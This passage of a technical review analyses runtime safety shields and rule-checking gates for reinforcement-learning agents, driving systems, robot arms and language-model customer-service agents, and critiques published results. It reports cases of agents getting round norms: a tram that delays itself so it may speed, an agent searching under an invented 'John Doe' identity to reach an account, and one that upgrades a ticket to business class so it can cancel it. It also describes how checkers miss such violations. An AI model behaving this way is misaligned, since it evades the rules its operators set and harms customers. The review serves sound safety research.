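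Alcaraz tested this on six small deterministic examples. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The policy with the highest reward waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. In another, a car may drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks its road, and it does so even though a longer legal route exists. Across the six examples, the reward-maximising policy broke the norm outright in three, avoided it in two and behaved as intended in one. Three versions of Alcaraz's method behaved as intended in four, five and six of the examples, respectively. The examples were built to cover the definition's cases, so they test whether the method follows the definition but do not measure how common norm avoidance is.

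Outside these examples, Alcaraz reports norm avoidance in agents that learned under the guidance of normative advisors, and finds signs of it in Neufeld's earlier work on learning agents. Neither case involved a shield added to an already trained policy. A policy trained without the shield cannot have learned which exceptions the shield recognises, so it can only trigger them by accident. The all-or-nothing player did this whenever a trap forced its first violation and it went on to eat more ghosts.

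A shield that checks each action only against the norms currently in force would not stop avoidance. The tram breaks no rule by waiting, and once it is late the shield has to let it speed. To prevent this, the norms would have to allow speeding only when the tram did not cause its own delay, and the shield would need to record why the tram was late.

### What Pac-Man leaves out

The game program counts eaten ghosts independently of the supervisor's rules. This count gave the experiments a separate check on the supervisor, and it revealed the vegetarian player's accident with the power pellet. Few settings outside games offer a count that is so exact and easy to obtain.

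The vegan test has only one norm, however, and the supervisor covers it, so no uncovered norm can be violated. Displacement could still occur, for example if blocking a move leads Pac-Man into a trap a few steps later, but nobody has replayed the blocked moves to check. The supervisor also receives the exact positions of everything in the maze. Neufeld and colleagues warn that in more complex applications its decisions will depend on how accurately the agent can estimate the relevant facts.

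The ghosts move at random and do not exploit patterns in the supervisor's behavior, so the results provide little evidence about enforcement against an opponent who knows the rules. Three players, one of them random, are also too few to estimate how well the violation rate before enforcement predicts the rate that remains afterward.

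## Experiments with simulated vehicles and robot arms

The Pac-Man supervisor received the exact position of every ghost and had only five moves to check. A shield for a vehicle or robot arm has to check continuous commands and account for momentum. In the most recent experiments, it also has to identify from camera images what the robot might hit.

### Masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks

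In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on two simulated control tasks. One task is to balance a pendulum upright, and the other is to hold a quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. For each task, they computed one winning region for all three shields, so any difference between the shields comes from how they changed the commands.

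The researchers trained policies with five versions of standard learning algorithms, ten times each. As the theory predicts, no shielded policy broke a limit, while unshielded policies kept breaking limits even after their learning levelled off.

On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with a randomly chosen safe one earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection. Projection makes the smallest possible change at each step, but this usually puts the command at the edge of the safe range, which leaves few safe commands for the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. Minimizing the change at each step can therefore lead to more interference over a whole episode. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback.

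Krasowski and colleagues also report that replacement relied less on the shield than masking did, but that comparison is weak because their "intervention rate" for masking measures the size of the safe range of commands, not a share of steps.

All these policies were shielded during training, so the benchmark does not show the effect of adding a shield to a finished policy, but it does show that training can leave a policy dependent on its shield. After a correction, the learning algorithm can store either the command that the policy proposed or the one that the shield substituted. In 30 test episodes on the pendulum, policies trained with projection and the discrete-action version of the PPO algorithm still needed correction in an average of 28 percent of steps if the algorithm had stored the substitutes. They needed almost no correction if it had stored the proposals and penalized each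 correction.

PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but substituted commands do not. Storing the substitutes did no harm with TD3, which does not make this assumption. None of these policies broke a limit with the shield on, so counting violations under the shield would not have shown which policies depended on it.

### Repairing a driving system's plan

Traffic law requires more than staying within a set of safe states. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) enforced a formal version of Chinese traffic law on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo plans its path as a list of waypoints, each with a time, position and speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering and braking. REDriver checks the plan before it reaches the control module and alters it if a violation looks likely. It then checks the resulting commands for requirements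 that don't involve the path. In fog, for example, it switches on the fog lights and hazard lights.

The formal rules contain exceptions and deadlines. A car within 2 metres of the stop line at a red light must slow to below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds, unless it is turning right. If it is turning right and no vehicle or pedestrian has priority, it must be moving within two seconds. Because this second rule requires the car to move, blocking actions is not enough to enforce it.

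REDriver gives each plan a robustness score $\rho$, which measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule. A condition of the form $f\ge 0$ scores the value of $f$. Other rules combine these scores:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi)=-\rho(\varphi),\qquad \rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)=\min\{\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\},\qquad \rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2)=\max\{\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\}.$$

"Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned speed peaks at 85 km/h, the score is 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. REDriver intervenes when the score falls to a threshold $\theta$ or below, because its predictions about other road users may be wrong.

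In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the car approaches a light that will be red in 8 seconds, when the plan puts the car 0.75 metres past the stop line. The repair has three steps:

1. REDriver finds the earliest waypoint at which the score is too low. With $\theta=10$, this is the waypoint at 6 seconds, where the car is 8.15 metres from the line. The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so the score is 6.15.
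2. It calculates how much the score would change with each quantity that the car controls. The minimum and maximum have no derivative where two scores are equal, so it uses smooth approximations of them. The distances to the stop line and to the junction are equal here, and each has a derivative of 0.5.
3. It picks the quantity with the largest derivative $D$ and changes it by $\delta=(\theta-\rho)/D$, which is $(10-6.15)/0.5=7.7$ metres. If the change lowers the score, REDriver halves it until the score rises.

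The waypoint at 6 seconds moves back 7.7 metres. The score rises to 13.85 instead of 10 because moving the car changes both distances.

The repair treats each quantity separately and leaves the other waypoints unchanged. In the example, the car would cover 3.3 metres in the two seconds before the altered waypoint and 16.6 metres in the two seconds after it, and would still cross the line on red. REDriver depends on Apollo replanning as it drives, so that each repair affects only the next stretch of road. The score also mixes units because one rule can compare metres with metres per second, so a threshold such as 0.7 has no single physical meaning.

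### Which traffic laws REDriver enforced

Sun and colleagues replayed simulated scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law, so the violation rates before enforcement are much higher than in ordinary driving. They ran each scenario 100 times and counted a law as enforced if more than half of the runs complied. Without enforcement, Apollo always complied in fewer than half of the runs.

By this standard, REDriver enforced seven of the fourteen rules tested: five on traffic lights, one on changing lanes, and one of the two on speed limits. The average improvement in compliance ranged from 30 percentage points for lane changes to 56 for the green, yellow and red light rules, each at the best of thirteen thresholds.

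The seven failures involved the other speed-limit rule, another traffic-light rule, a general rule on signals, and the rules on overtaking, left turn signals, right turn signals and warning signals. Sun and colleagues attribute all seven to features the simulator does not support. For instance, REDriver sent the command to turn on the fog lights, but the simulated car had none. These failures therefore provide little evidence about the method.

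A closer test at three junctions used the traffic-light law. The table shows how many of 100 runs broke it:

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, $\theta=0$ | REDriver, $\theta=0.7$ | REDriver, $\theta=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 60 | 27 | 1 | 20 |
| Single-direction | 82 | 74 | 5 | 65 |
| T-junction | 55 | 59 | 50 | 57 |

Of the three junctions, the T-junction had the fewest violations before enforcement but by far the most with REDriver at its best settings. At the other two, Apollo broke the law through excess caution, stopping at a green light when it had room to pass, and REDriver could correct this by changing the plan. The correction also shortened the average trip at the double-lined junction from 71 to 45 seconds.

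The T-junction had heavy traffic, and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command, which overrides the plan and which REDriver could not control. With 100 runs per setting, the number that broke the law fell from 55 to 45 even at the best threshold, a drop that could be due to chance.

The threshold had a large effect. At 0, REDriver often reacted too late. At 1.0, it altered many plans that were already lawful, since lawful plans often score exactly 1. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of plans it altered at the T-junction from 8 to 52 percent. The added interventions led to more violations at all three junctions.

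### Shields written as short programs

Shi and colleagues' 2024 shields are small enough to print in full. For the quadcopter, which has a tilt angle $\eta$ and a rate of turn $\omega$, the shield first computes a backup command

$$\kappa=-0.48\,\eta-1.29\,\omega.$$

If the policy's command differs from $\kappa$ by more than 0.59, the shield uses $\kappa$ instead. For example, with $\eta=0.5$ and $\omega=0.2$, the backup command is about $-0.50$. The shield would replace a proposal of 0.3, which differs from the backup command by 0.80, but would allow a proposal of 0.

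The design starts with a search that adjusts the backup controller until a calculation shows that it is safe from every permitted starting state. An optimiser then tunes the threshold, which is 0.59 here.

These shields prevented every violation in the tests, but the number of interventions varied greatly:

| System | Violations per 1,000 runs, no shield | Interventions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
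| Quadcopter | 182 | 232 |
| Longer pendulum | 166 | 120 |
| Cart and pole, larger network | 96 | 690 |
| Self-driving, narrower road | 60 | 139 |
| Cart and pole, smaller network | 47 | 1,133 |
| Shorter pendulum | 41 | 45 |
| Self-driving, wider road | 35 | 127 |
| Line of four cars | 7 | 17 |

The shield for the smaller cart-and-pole network intervened about 24 times for every violation the network committed without a shield, compared with 1.3 times for the quadcopter. The number of violations before enforcement is therefore a poor predictor of how often a shield will intervene on a different system, though each system here also had its own shield.

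The longer pendulum had 166 violations without the shield but only 120 interventions with it, which is odd. A run with no intervention is the same as an unshielded run from the same state, so every run that would break a limit needs at least one intervention. Either some unshielded runs contained several violations, or the shielded runs started from safer states.

The shields averaged 313 interventions per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for an older design based on more complicated formulas. On average, the share of necessary interventions was 10.2 percent higher than with the older design. Some interventions were still unnecessary, and they slowed the policies down. The unshielded policies took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state. With the shield they took 23.6, almost as many as the 25.1 that the backup controllers took alone.

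A shield can also increase the number of violations. When Shi and colleagues picked the thresholds at random, the systems averaged 117 violations per 1,000 runs, compared with 79 without a shield. The number of interventions doubled to 642. A threshold that is too loose lets violations through but doesn't add any, so some interventions must have caused new ones. This is probably because the researchers verified the backup controller from the permitted starting states, while the shield can switch to it from any state the policy reaches.

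Another variant omitted the search that makes the backup controller safe, and 43 violations remained. The full method's zero violation counts also depend on an accurate model of each system. The model's mean squared error was about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is realistic for a simulator but not for a real vehicle.

Verifying part of a policy in advance can reduce the number of interventions, because the shield then needs to check proposals only in states that the proof does not cover. The intervention rate is

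$$P(\text{uncertified state})\times P(\text{unsafe proposal}\mid\text{uncertified state}).$$

Suppose one policy spends 10 percent of its steps in uncertified states and proposes an unsafe action in 20 percent of those steps. Another spends 40 percent of its steps in uncertified states but proposes an unsafe action in only 5 percent of them. The shield overrides each policy in 2 percent of its total steps. If the shield misjudges some uncertified states, the second policy may be at greater risk because it spends four times as much of its time in uncertified states.

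### From camera images to obstacles

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output a short series of arm movements. These models do not receive a list of objects and their positions, so a safety filter has to build one.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, do this in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at an image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
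2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements turn its pixels into points in space.
3. The program removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. A control barrier filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

Hu and colleagues' system and Shi and colleagues' shields are both called AEGIS, but they are unrelated.

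The shield in *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats everything in view as an obstacle unless the task requires contact with it. A vision-language model identifies the target and the destination from the instruction, and an image-segmentation program finds their pixels. The shield removes the robot's own body from the scene and exempts the target, the surface beneath it and the destination where contact is appropriate, but still treats anything it cannot identify as an obstacle.

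The two designs will probably fail in different ways. VLSA does not protect against a hazard that the vision-language model did not name. CarryOn's shield also protects against unnamed objects, but it may block harmless movements near them. It can also miss a hazard if the segmentation program labels the hazard as the target.

CarryOn's shield next predicts where the hand will go. An arm lags behind its commands and carries on moving for a moment after they change, so the shield models the hand's position $p$ as

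$$\ddot p=\omega_n^2\,(p^{\text{goal}}-p)-2\omega_n\,\dot p,$$

where $p^{\text{goal}}$ is the position that the command aims for and $\omega_n$ sets how quickly the arm responds. It predicts the next five movements, or a quarter of a second, and includes any object that the hand is carrying.

The shield allows only the movements before the first one that would bring the hand or the carried object within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. For example, if the predicted distances are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 centimetres, the arm executes only the first three movements. If even the first is too close, the arm briefly retreats up and away from the obstacle, then takes a new observation. VLSA instead redirects a movement around the obstacle while the arm is making it.

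### Fewer violations without more completed tasks

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated exercises for robot arms. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version is run for 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. Hu and colleagues report that their filter improved collision avoidance by more than 50 percent and task success by nearly 10 percent. A collision does not end an episode, so an arm that knocks over the obstacle and then finishes its task still counts as successful.

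Wang and colleagues used LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, and separated safe completions from those with a violation. In half of their episodes, the arm must avoid objects on a table, and in the other half it must avoid hands and objects in free space. Each half has three levels of 150 episodes, for a total of 900 episodes per policy. An episode counts as violating if the arm breaks at least one constraint.

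Wang and colleagues tested four policies without a shield, with their own adaptation of VLSA, and with CarryOn's shield. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ appears twice, first in its original form and then after further training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. Each cell gives the share of violating episodes, followed by the share of safe completions:

| Policy | No shield | VLSA | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
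| VLAct | 69.3% / 4.3% | 44.8% / 13.0% | 26.1% / 13.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% / 6.9% | 42.0% / 12.3% | 17.2% / 14.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, original | 71.1% / 6.7% | 49.8% / 12.7% | 22.7% / 14.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, safety-trained | 52.6% / 25.3% | 37.7% / 25.4% | 6.1% / 25.6% |

CarryOn's shield left the fewest violations for every policy. For the safety-trained one, it cut violating episodes from 52.6 to 6.1 percent, but safe completions hardly changed. Converting the percentages to numbers of episodes shows what happened instead:

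| Outcome for safety-trained $\pi_{0.5}$ | No shield | VLSA | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a violation | 228 | 229 | 230 |
| At least one violation | 473 | 339 | 55 |
| No violation, task unfinished | 199 | 332 | 615 |

CarryOn's shield reduced the number of episodes with violations by 418 but added only 2 safe completions. In the rest, the robot avoided violations but did not finish the task. A shield that stops an arm before it touches an obstacle does not give the policy a route around the obstacle. The policy may propose the same movement after each retreat until time runs out, although Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They list a better balance between protection and task completion as future work.

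The method that prevented fewer violations sometimes produced more safe completions. At the top level of the hand-avoidance tasks, the safety-trained policy completed 29.3 percent of episodes safely with VLSA and 16.0 percent with CarryOn's shield. Yet violations remained in 54.0 percent of episodes with VLSA and 3.3 percent with CarryOn's shield. The other three policies also completed more of these episodes safely with VLSA. Steering around an obstacle may suit these tasks better than stopping and retreating.

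Safety training raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s safe completions from 6.7 to 25.3 percent but still left violations in more than half of episodes. Adding CarryOn's shield to the original policy cut violations to 22.7 percent but raised safe completions only to 14.6 percent. The shield is better at stopping unsafe movements, while training on demonstrations can teach a policy a safe route.

At the same hand-avoidance level, the violation rate before enforcement can be a poor predictor of the rate after it. Without a shield, the original $\pi_{0.5}$ violated a constraint in 85.3 percent of episodes and the safety-trained version in 80.7 percent. With CarryOn's shield, the rates were 38.7 and 3.3 percent. With 150 episodes each, chance cannot explain the difference between the shielded policies. Perhaps the safety-trained policy had learned to move away from a hazard after an interruption, while the original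 returned to it. Testing this would require replaying both policies from the same retreats.

### Where the remaining violations come from

The benchmark identifies violations using its simulator rather than the shield's cameras, so its count can include hazards that the shield did not detect. Wang and colleagues do not sort the remaining violations by cause, but the designs of the two filters suggest possible causes.

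Perception error is the most obvious possible cause of the collisions that remain under VLSA. VLSA's proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle assumes that the system has picked out the right object and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre. This removes stray measurements, but it may also remove an object's long handle. The ellipsoid would then be too small, and the proof would not apply.

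Delay can also leave the shield with an outdated view of its surroundings. CarryOn's perception step takes 171 milliseconds on average, and its distance check takes 21. The shield predicts the robot's motion but not the motion of obstacles. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers 8.5 centimetres during the perception step, which is more than the shield's 6.67-centimetre threshold. The shield may therefore fail around a moving person even if it works well around a stationary box.

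VLSA's proof covers the robot's hand, and CarryOn's shield also covers what the hand is carrying, but neither filter checks the elbow or forearm for contact. CarryOn's shield has to permit contact with the target and the destination, so it cannot detect whether the hand grips the target too hard or sets it down on its side.

Other norms do not involve distance. In one of CarryOn's demonstrations, a vegetarian user asked for food, and the robot lifted a lid and found meat where its memory recorded a carrot. The planning part of CarryOn had to reject the meat, because the shield has no rule about food and would have let the arm carry it safely to the bowl.

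REDriver failed to enforce some laws because the simulated car lacked the necessary equipment or because another part of Apollo made the final decision. These failures fit none of the groups above. Sun and colleagues assumed accurate sensor data, which ruled out perception errors, and REDriver's rules already included the laws it failed to enforce.

### A real robot arm

Wang and colleagues also tested their shield on a Franka Research 3 arm with one external camera and one on its wrist. They had trained the policy to move a carrot with no obstacles present, and then placed an obstacle in the way. The robot completed all 20 attempts without touching the obstacle when the shield was on, compared with none of 20 when it was off.

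This is strong evidence that the shield works in this setup, although after 20 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The baseline is also easy to beat because the policy was trained without obstacles.

Unlike in the simulation, the arm safely completed the task in nearly every run where the shield prevented a collision. The task was a single transfer past one obstacle, and retreating upwards may have been enough to let the arm pass over it. In a longer demonstration, the same kind of shield steered a carrot past a rice cooker, but when the carrot fell back into the pan, the policy could not pick it up again. A separate recovery program had to retrieve it before the policy could finish serving.

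## Live trials with language-model agents

When a shield stops a robot arm, the policy receives a new camera image and proposes another movement. A language-model agent instead receives a written refusal, which can include the rule and a suggested remedy. The agent's next action affects the violations that remain and its chances of finishing the task.

### A refused call and what follows

In an airline episode from the trial by Sah and colleagues, for example, the rules required the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. The agent proposed a call to the flight-change tool without asking who the customer was. The gate blocked the call and returned a message that the agent first had to verify the customer by passport, or by email address and postcode. The agent then asked for these details, verified the customer and finished the task within the rules.

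The refusal included an easy remedy for this block, but there is no such remedy when, for example, the customer wants something the rules forbid.

### A checker that shares the agent's model

Sah and colleagues used the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of $\tau$-bench, the predecessor of $\tau^2$-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. The agents were two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller GLM-4-9B, each tested in three designs. In the first, every call ran unchecked. In the second, the same model planned each step, wrote the call and then checked it against general criteria. In the third, the checker also received the company's rules. Three runs per task gave 2,970 episodes in total.

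The table gives the share of episodes that ended in safe success, followed by the share that reached the goal but contained a violation:

| Agent and domain | No checker | General checker | Checker with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.0% / 20.0% | 0.6% / 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% | 5.3% / 20.7% | 4.7% / 20.7% |
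| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% / 2.3% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 2.9% / 2.6% |

For the larger model in retail, the checker with the rules lowered unsafe success from 21.2 to 20.9 percent, a difference of one episode in 345. In the airline tasks, the smaller model went from 1 safe success in 150 episodes to 7 with that checker. It had 8 with the general checker, so knowing the rules does not explain the gain. The added planning step may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance. Planning and checking also doubled or nearly tripled the text that the models processed per episode, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

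They also report that the checker stopped 94.1 percent of the larger model's non-compliant proposals in retail. This is hard to square with the violations that a script found in the logs. The next table gives the share of episodes with each type of violation, pooled over all three designs:

| Type of violation | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | GLM-4-9B, airline | GLM-4-9B, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
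| No identity check | 1.3% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 1.3% |
| No customer confirmation | 10.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.6% |
| Invented or untraceable data | 14.4% | 93.7% | 68.9% | 45.9% |

By this count, about 970 of the larger model's 1,035 retail episodes contained invented or untraceable data. Only 345 of the 1,035 ran without a checker, so at least 625 of the checked episodes contained such a violation. If these were the 6 percent of violations that got through, the checker must have rejected nearly 10,000 others, but it issued fewer than 2,700 rejections in the whole study. The 94 percent must therefore refer to a narrower set of violations than the script counted.

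The checker had instructions to approve any search for a customer's ID, because the agent needs that search to identify the customer. This may be one reason a search under an invented name passed.

The script may also have been too strict. Its third type includes identifiers that the agent did not retrieve from the database, which, read literally, covers those the customer supplied. In one airline episode, a customer demanded a refund for a ticket they said they had bought ten hours earlier. The record showed that the purchase was more than 24 hours old, so the checker blocked the refund, and the agent explained the rule and passed the case to a human. Sah and colleagues present this as a successful recovery by GPT-OSS-20B under the checker with the rules, yet their results show no safe successes for that combination. Either the example comes from another run or the script counted it as a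 violation. A language model also reviewed the script's labels, but it was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two agents under test.

Recovery after a rejection was uncommon. By the broader of two measures, under the checker with the rules, the larger model completed 20.9 percent of airline tasks and 17.4 percent of retail tasks after a rejection, and the smaller model completed 23.9 and 6.1 percent. These figures include unsafe successes. Because safe successes were so rare in retail, most of the larger model's recoveries there must have contained a violation. The narrower measure, which covers only rejections on safety grounds, was zero in retail, but it includes only three cases for the larger model.

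Agents succeeded in 21.3 percent of episodes with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7 percent of those with only rejections, and 7.7 percent of those with both. Tool errors were therefore at least as large an obstacle as the checker.

After three rejections in one turn, the system executed the last proposal anyway. This loophole affected only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result. When Sah and colleagues recalculated as if those episodes had ended at the third rejection, they counted one fewer success.

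### Did blocked agents turn to invented identifiers?

In their review, Dantas and colleagues interpret these results as displacement. In their view, blocked agents invented credentials to get around the block, then kept inventing more when the checker rejected those too. They rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low" and note that nobody has replicated the figures.

The trial does not show whether agents invented information more often after blocks, because its table of violation types pools episodes with and without a checker. The main example of an invented identity comes from a run without a checker, so no block preceded it. A retail customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search and gave the agent access to an account.

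The outcomes also show no sign that blocks pushed agents to use invented identifiers, which would probably have raised unsafe success in retail. With the checker, unsafe success there fell by one episode for the larger model and rose by about one for the smaller. Agents rarely got stuck in repeated rejections, since more than 95 percent of rejections were isolated.

Displacement may still have occurred in some episodes. Checking this would require counting invented identifiers separately for each design and replaying the blocked calls.

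### When a block raises task success

Gates written as ordinary program code have produced a very different result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four of them on the 50 airline tasks of $\tau^2$-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the rules forbid. Without gates, 78 percent of the weaker agent's failures left the database in a wrong state with no error message. The gates read the database before a change and refuse four kinds of call:

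- cancelling a booking that does not qualify for cancellation
- changing baggage against the allowance rules
- changing the number of passengers
- changing a record that the agent has not yet read

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the gates raised task success from 74 to 105 of 250 runs (29.6 to 42.0 percent). A repetition with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The agent also solved tasks more consistently, with the share solved in all five attempts rising from 8 to 26 percent.

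Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be due to chance.

The stronger GPT-5.2 proposed forbidden changes less often, and the gates refused a call in 43 of its 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate still rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. However, the 95 percent interval for this gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test.

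Enforcement could raise success here because the benchmark scores the final state of the database, and a forbidden change usually makes that state wrong. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without. The agent did not need to find another route, since the task mainly required leaving the booking unchanged. In the retail example above, however, the agent reached the correct final state despite the invented identity. Blocking that kind of violation cannot raise success and may lower it.

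The four gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate stopped changes that the reference solution makes. The researchers also removed one gate at a time from a set of five. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6 points. This supports the view that the cancellation gate mattered most, but 2 points is far less than the total gain.

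Agents did not always recover after a gate blocked a call. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The gates also added nothing when the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64 when gates were added, largely because a programming error in one gate blocked corrected calls.

Reddy and colleagues used the same set of tasks to write and test the gates, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks. Their trial shows how the gates affected task success, but they did not count the violations that occurred with the gates on.

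### AgentSpec in three domains

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a small language for writing gates. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent, asking a person or taking a preset action. They tested it on a code-writing agent, a household robot and a driving system.

The code agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It prepared to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and passed 58 as harmless. They report that the rules caught more than 90 percent of unsafe executions. This matches 333 of 364, the total after excluding two categories where the agent's programs turned out to be harmless. Of the 31 unflagged programs in the other categories, 22 were in one category. The results do not show whether those programs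 would have done damage.

The agent controlling the household robot carried out between 0 and 79 percent of hazardous instructions without the rules, depending on the kind of hazard, and none with them. One rule covered 96 hazardous tasks by letting the robot pour liquid only onto a list of suitable objects, such as houseplants. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent with the rules.

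In the driving test, every run obeyed the law in eight scenarios chosen because the driving system normally broke the law or got stuck in them. The rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios. The driving system was Apollo, which REDriver also corrected, so this result is weak evidence of how a language model responds to a refusal.

People who had read detailed descriptions of the risks wrote these rules. When the language model o1 wrote them instead, they caught 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.6 percent and a recall of 71 percent, so the rules missed more than a quarter of the unsafe cases. Some rules also blocked too much, including one that banned pouring altogether and a driving rule that made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

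### Checking the plan as well as the call

A gate can stop a bad call but usually doesn't give the agent a complete plan for reaching the goal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write a plan before acting, as a graph of steps and conditions. A program verifier checks every path through the graph against formal rules. If a plan could cancel a booking without first checking that the customer has not yet flown, the verifier returns the error and the model tries again, up to eight times. During the task, a gate checks each call against the same rules and the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan.

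They compared this system with no gate, with a language model judging each call, and with the same rules translated into AgentSpec's language. The judge was always the same model as the agent. The table shows the number of violations in the 50 airline tasks, followed by the share of tasks completed without one:

| Agent | No gate | Model as judge | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 / 34% | 23 / 40% | 8 / 50% | 0 / 60% |
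| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 / 28% | 25 / 32% | 14 / 36% | 0 / 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 / 30% | 23 / 24% | 21 / 26% | 0 / 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 / 52% | 11 / 54% | 7 / 56% | 0 / 88% |

The zeros are guaranteed by construction, as they were for the gate of Sankar and colleagues. The rules were also partly fitted to the tasks, because He and colleagues corrected some of them and added missing ones while auditing the results. The differences between the other columns are more informative. Coded rules left fewer violations than the model judge for all four agents, though only slightly fewer for Claude Haiku 4.5.

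The clearest evidence of the gate's effect comes from comparing agents with and without it while keeping the planning the same. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62 percent of the airline tasks in both cases, but the gate raised the share completed without a violation from 38 to 62 percent. For GPT-5.4-mini, that share rose from 50 to 60 percent. In one run of 50 tasks per model, the gate removed violations without reducing the number of completed tasks.

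Planning explains much of the improvement elsewhere. In retail, Soteria raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of compliant completions from 46.5 to 90.4 percent. Without Soteria, the agent made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and it often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a human. A gate that only refuses calls would not have corrected these failures.

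Soteria did not always help agents finish more tasks. On 43 longer computer tasks, Opus completed 30.2 percent without a gate and 18.6 percent with Soteria, although its compliant completions rose from 11.6 to 18.6 percent. Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec depends on the number of planning attempts allowed. In five repeated airline trials with GPT-5.4-mini limited to three attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent compliant completions and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

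One unguarded run contained a case resembling Alcaraz's norm avoidance. A customer wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify. The agent upgraded it to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues regard as a workaround that the rules do not permit. No gate was on, so a block cannot have caused the workaround. Their formal cancellation rule accepts any business-class booking, so a gate using it might let the workaround through once the agent had checked that the customer had not flown.

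### Why the trials disagree

The most obvious difference is whether a model or code does the checking. A model that misinterprets a rule when writing a call may make the same mistake when judging it. The comparison by He and colleagues supports this, since the model judge removed none of the violations by Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6. Code does not have this weakness, but it can enforce only what its author wrote, as the faulty baggage gate shows.

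Rule coverage probably matters as much. In the trial by Sah and colleagues, the checker had instructions to approve the searches in which the agent could use an invented identity. A program with the same instructions would also have approved them. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The gate would also have to accept details typed by the customer, or it would block many legitimate calls.

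The remedies also differ in difficulty. An agent that forgot to check whether a customer had flown can make one more call and try again, but if a customer will not identify themselves, the agent may have no permitted way to finish the task.

Feedback alone does not explain the disagreement, because all three systems gave reasons for their refusals. Soteria also showed the agent what remained of its plan. Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, which makes the model generate a compliant call in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their trial cannot separate the effect of the block from the effect of the message.

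GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent by current standards, gained about as much from coded gates as GPT-5.2 did, so a strong agent is not necessary when the right response to a block is to leave the record unchanged. A stronger agent should still be better at finding a permitted route. No trial has kept the agents and rules the same and varied only the checker, the message or the difficulty of the remedy.

### Violations that come back later

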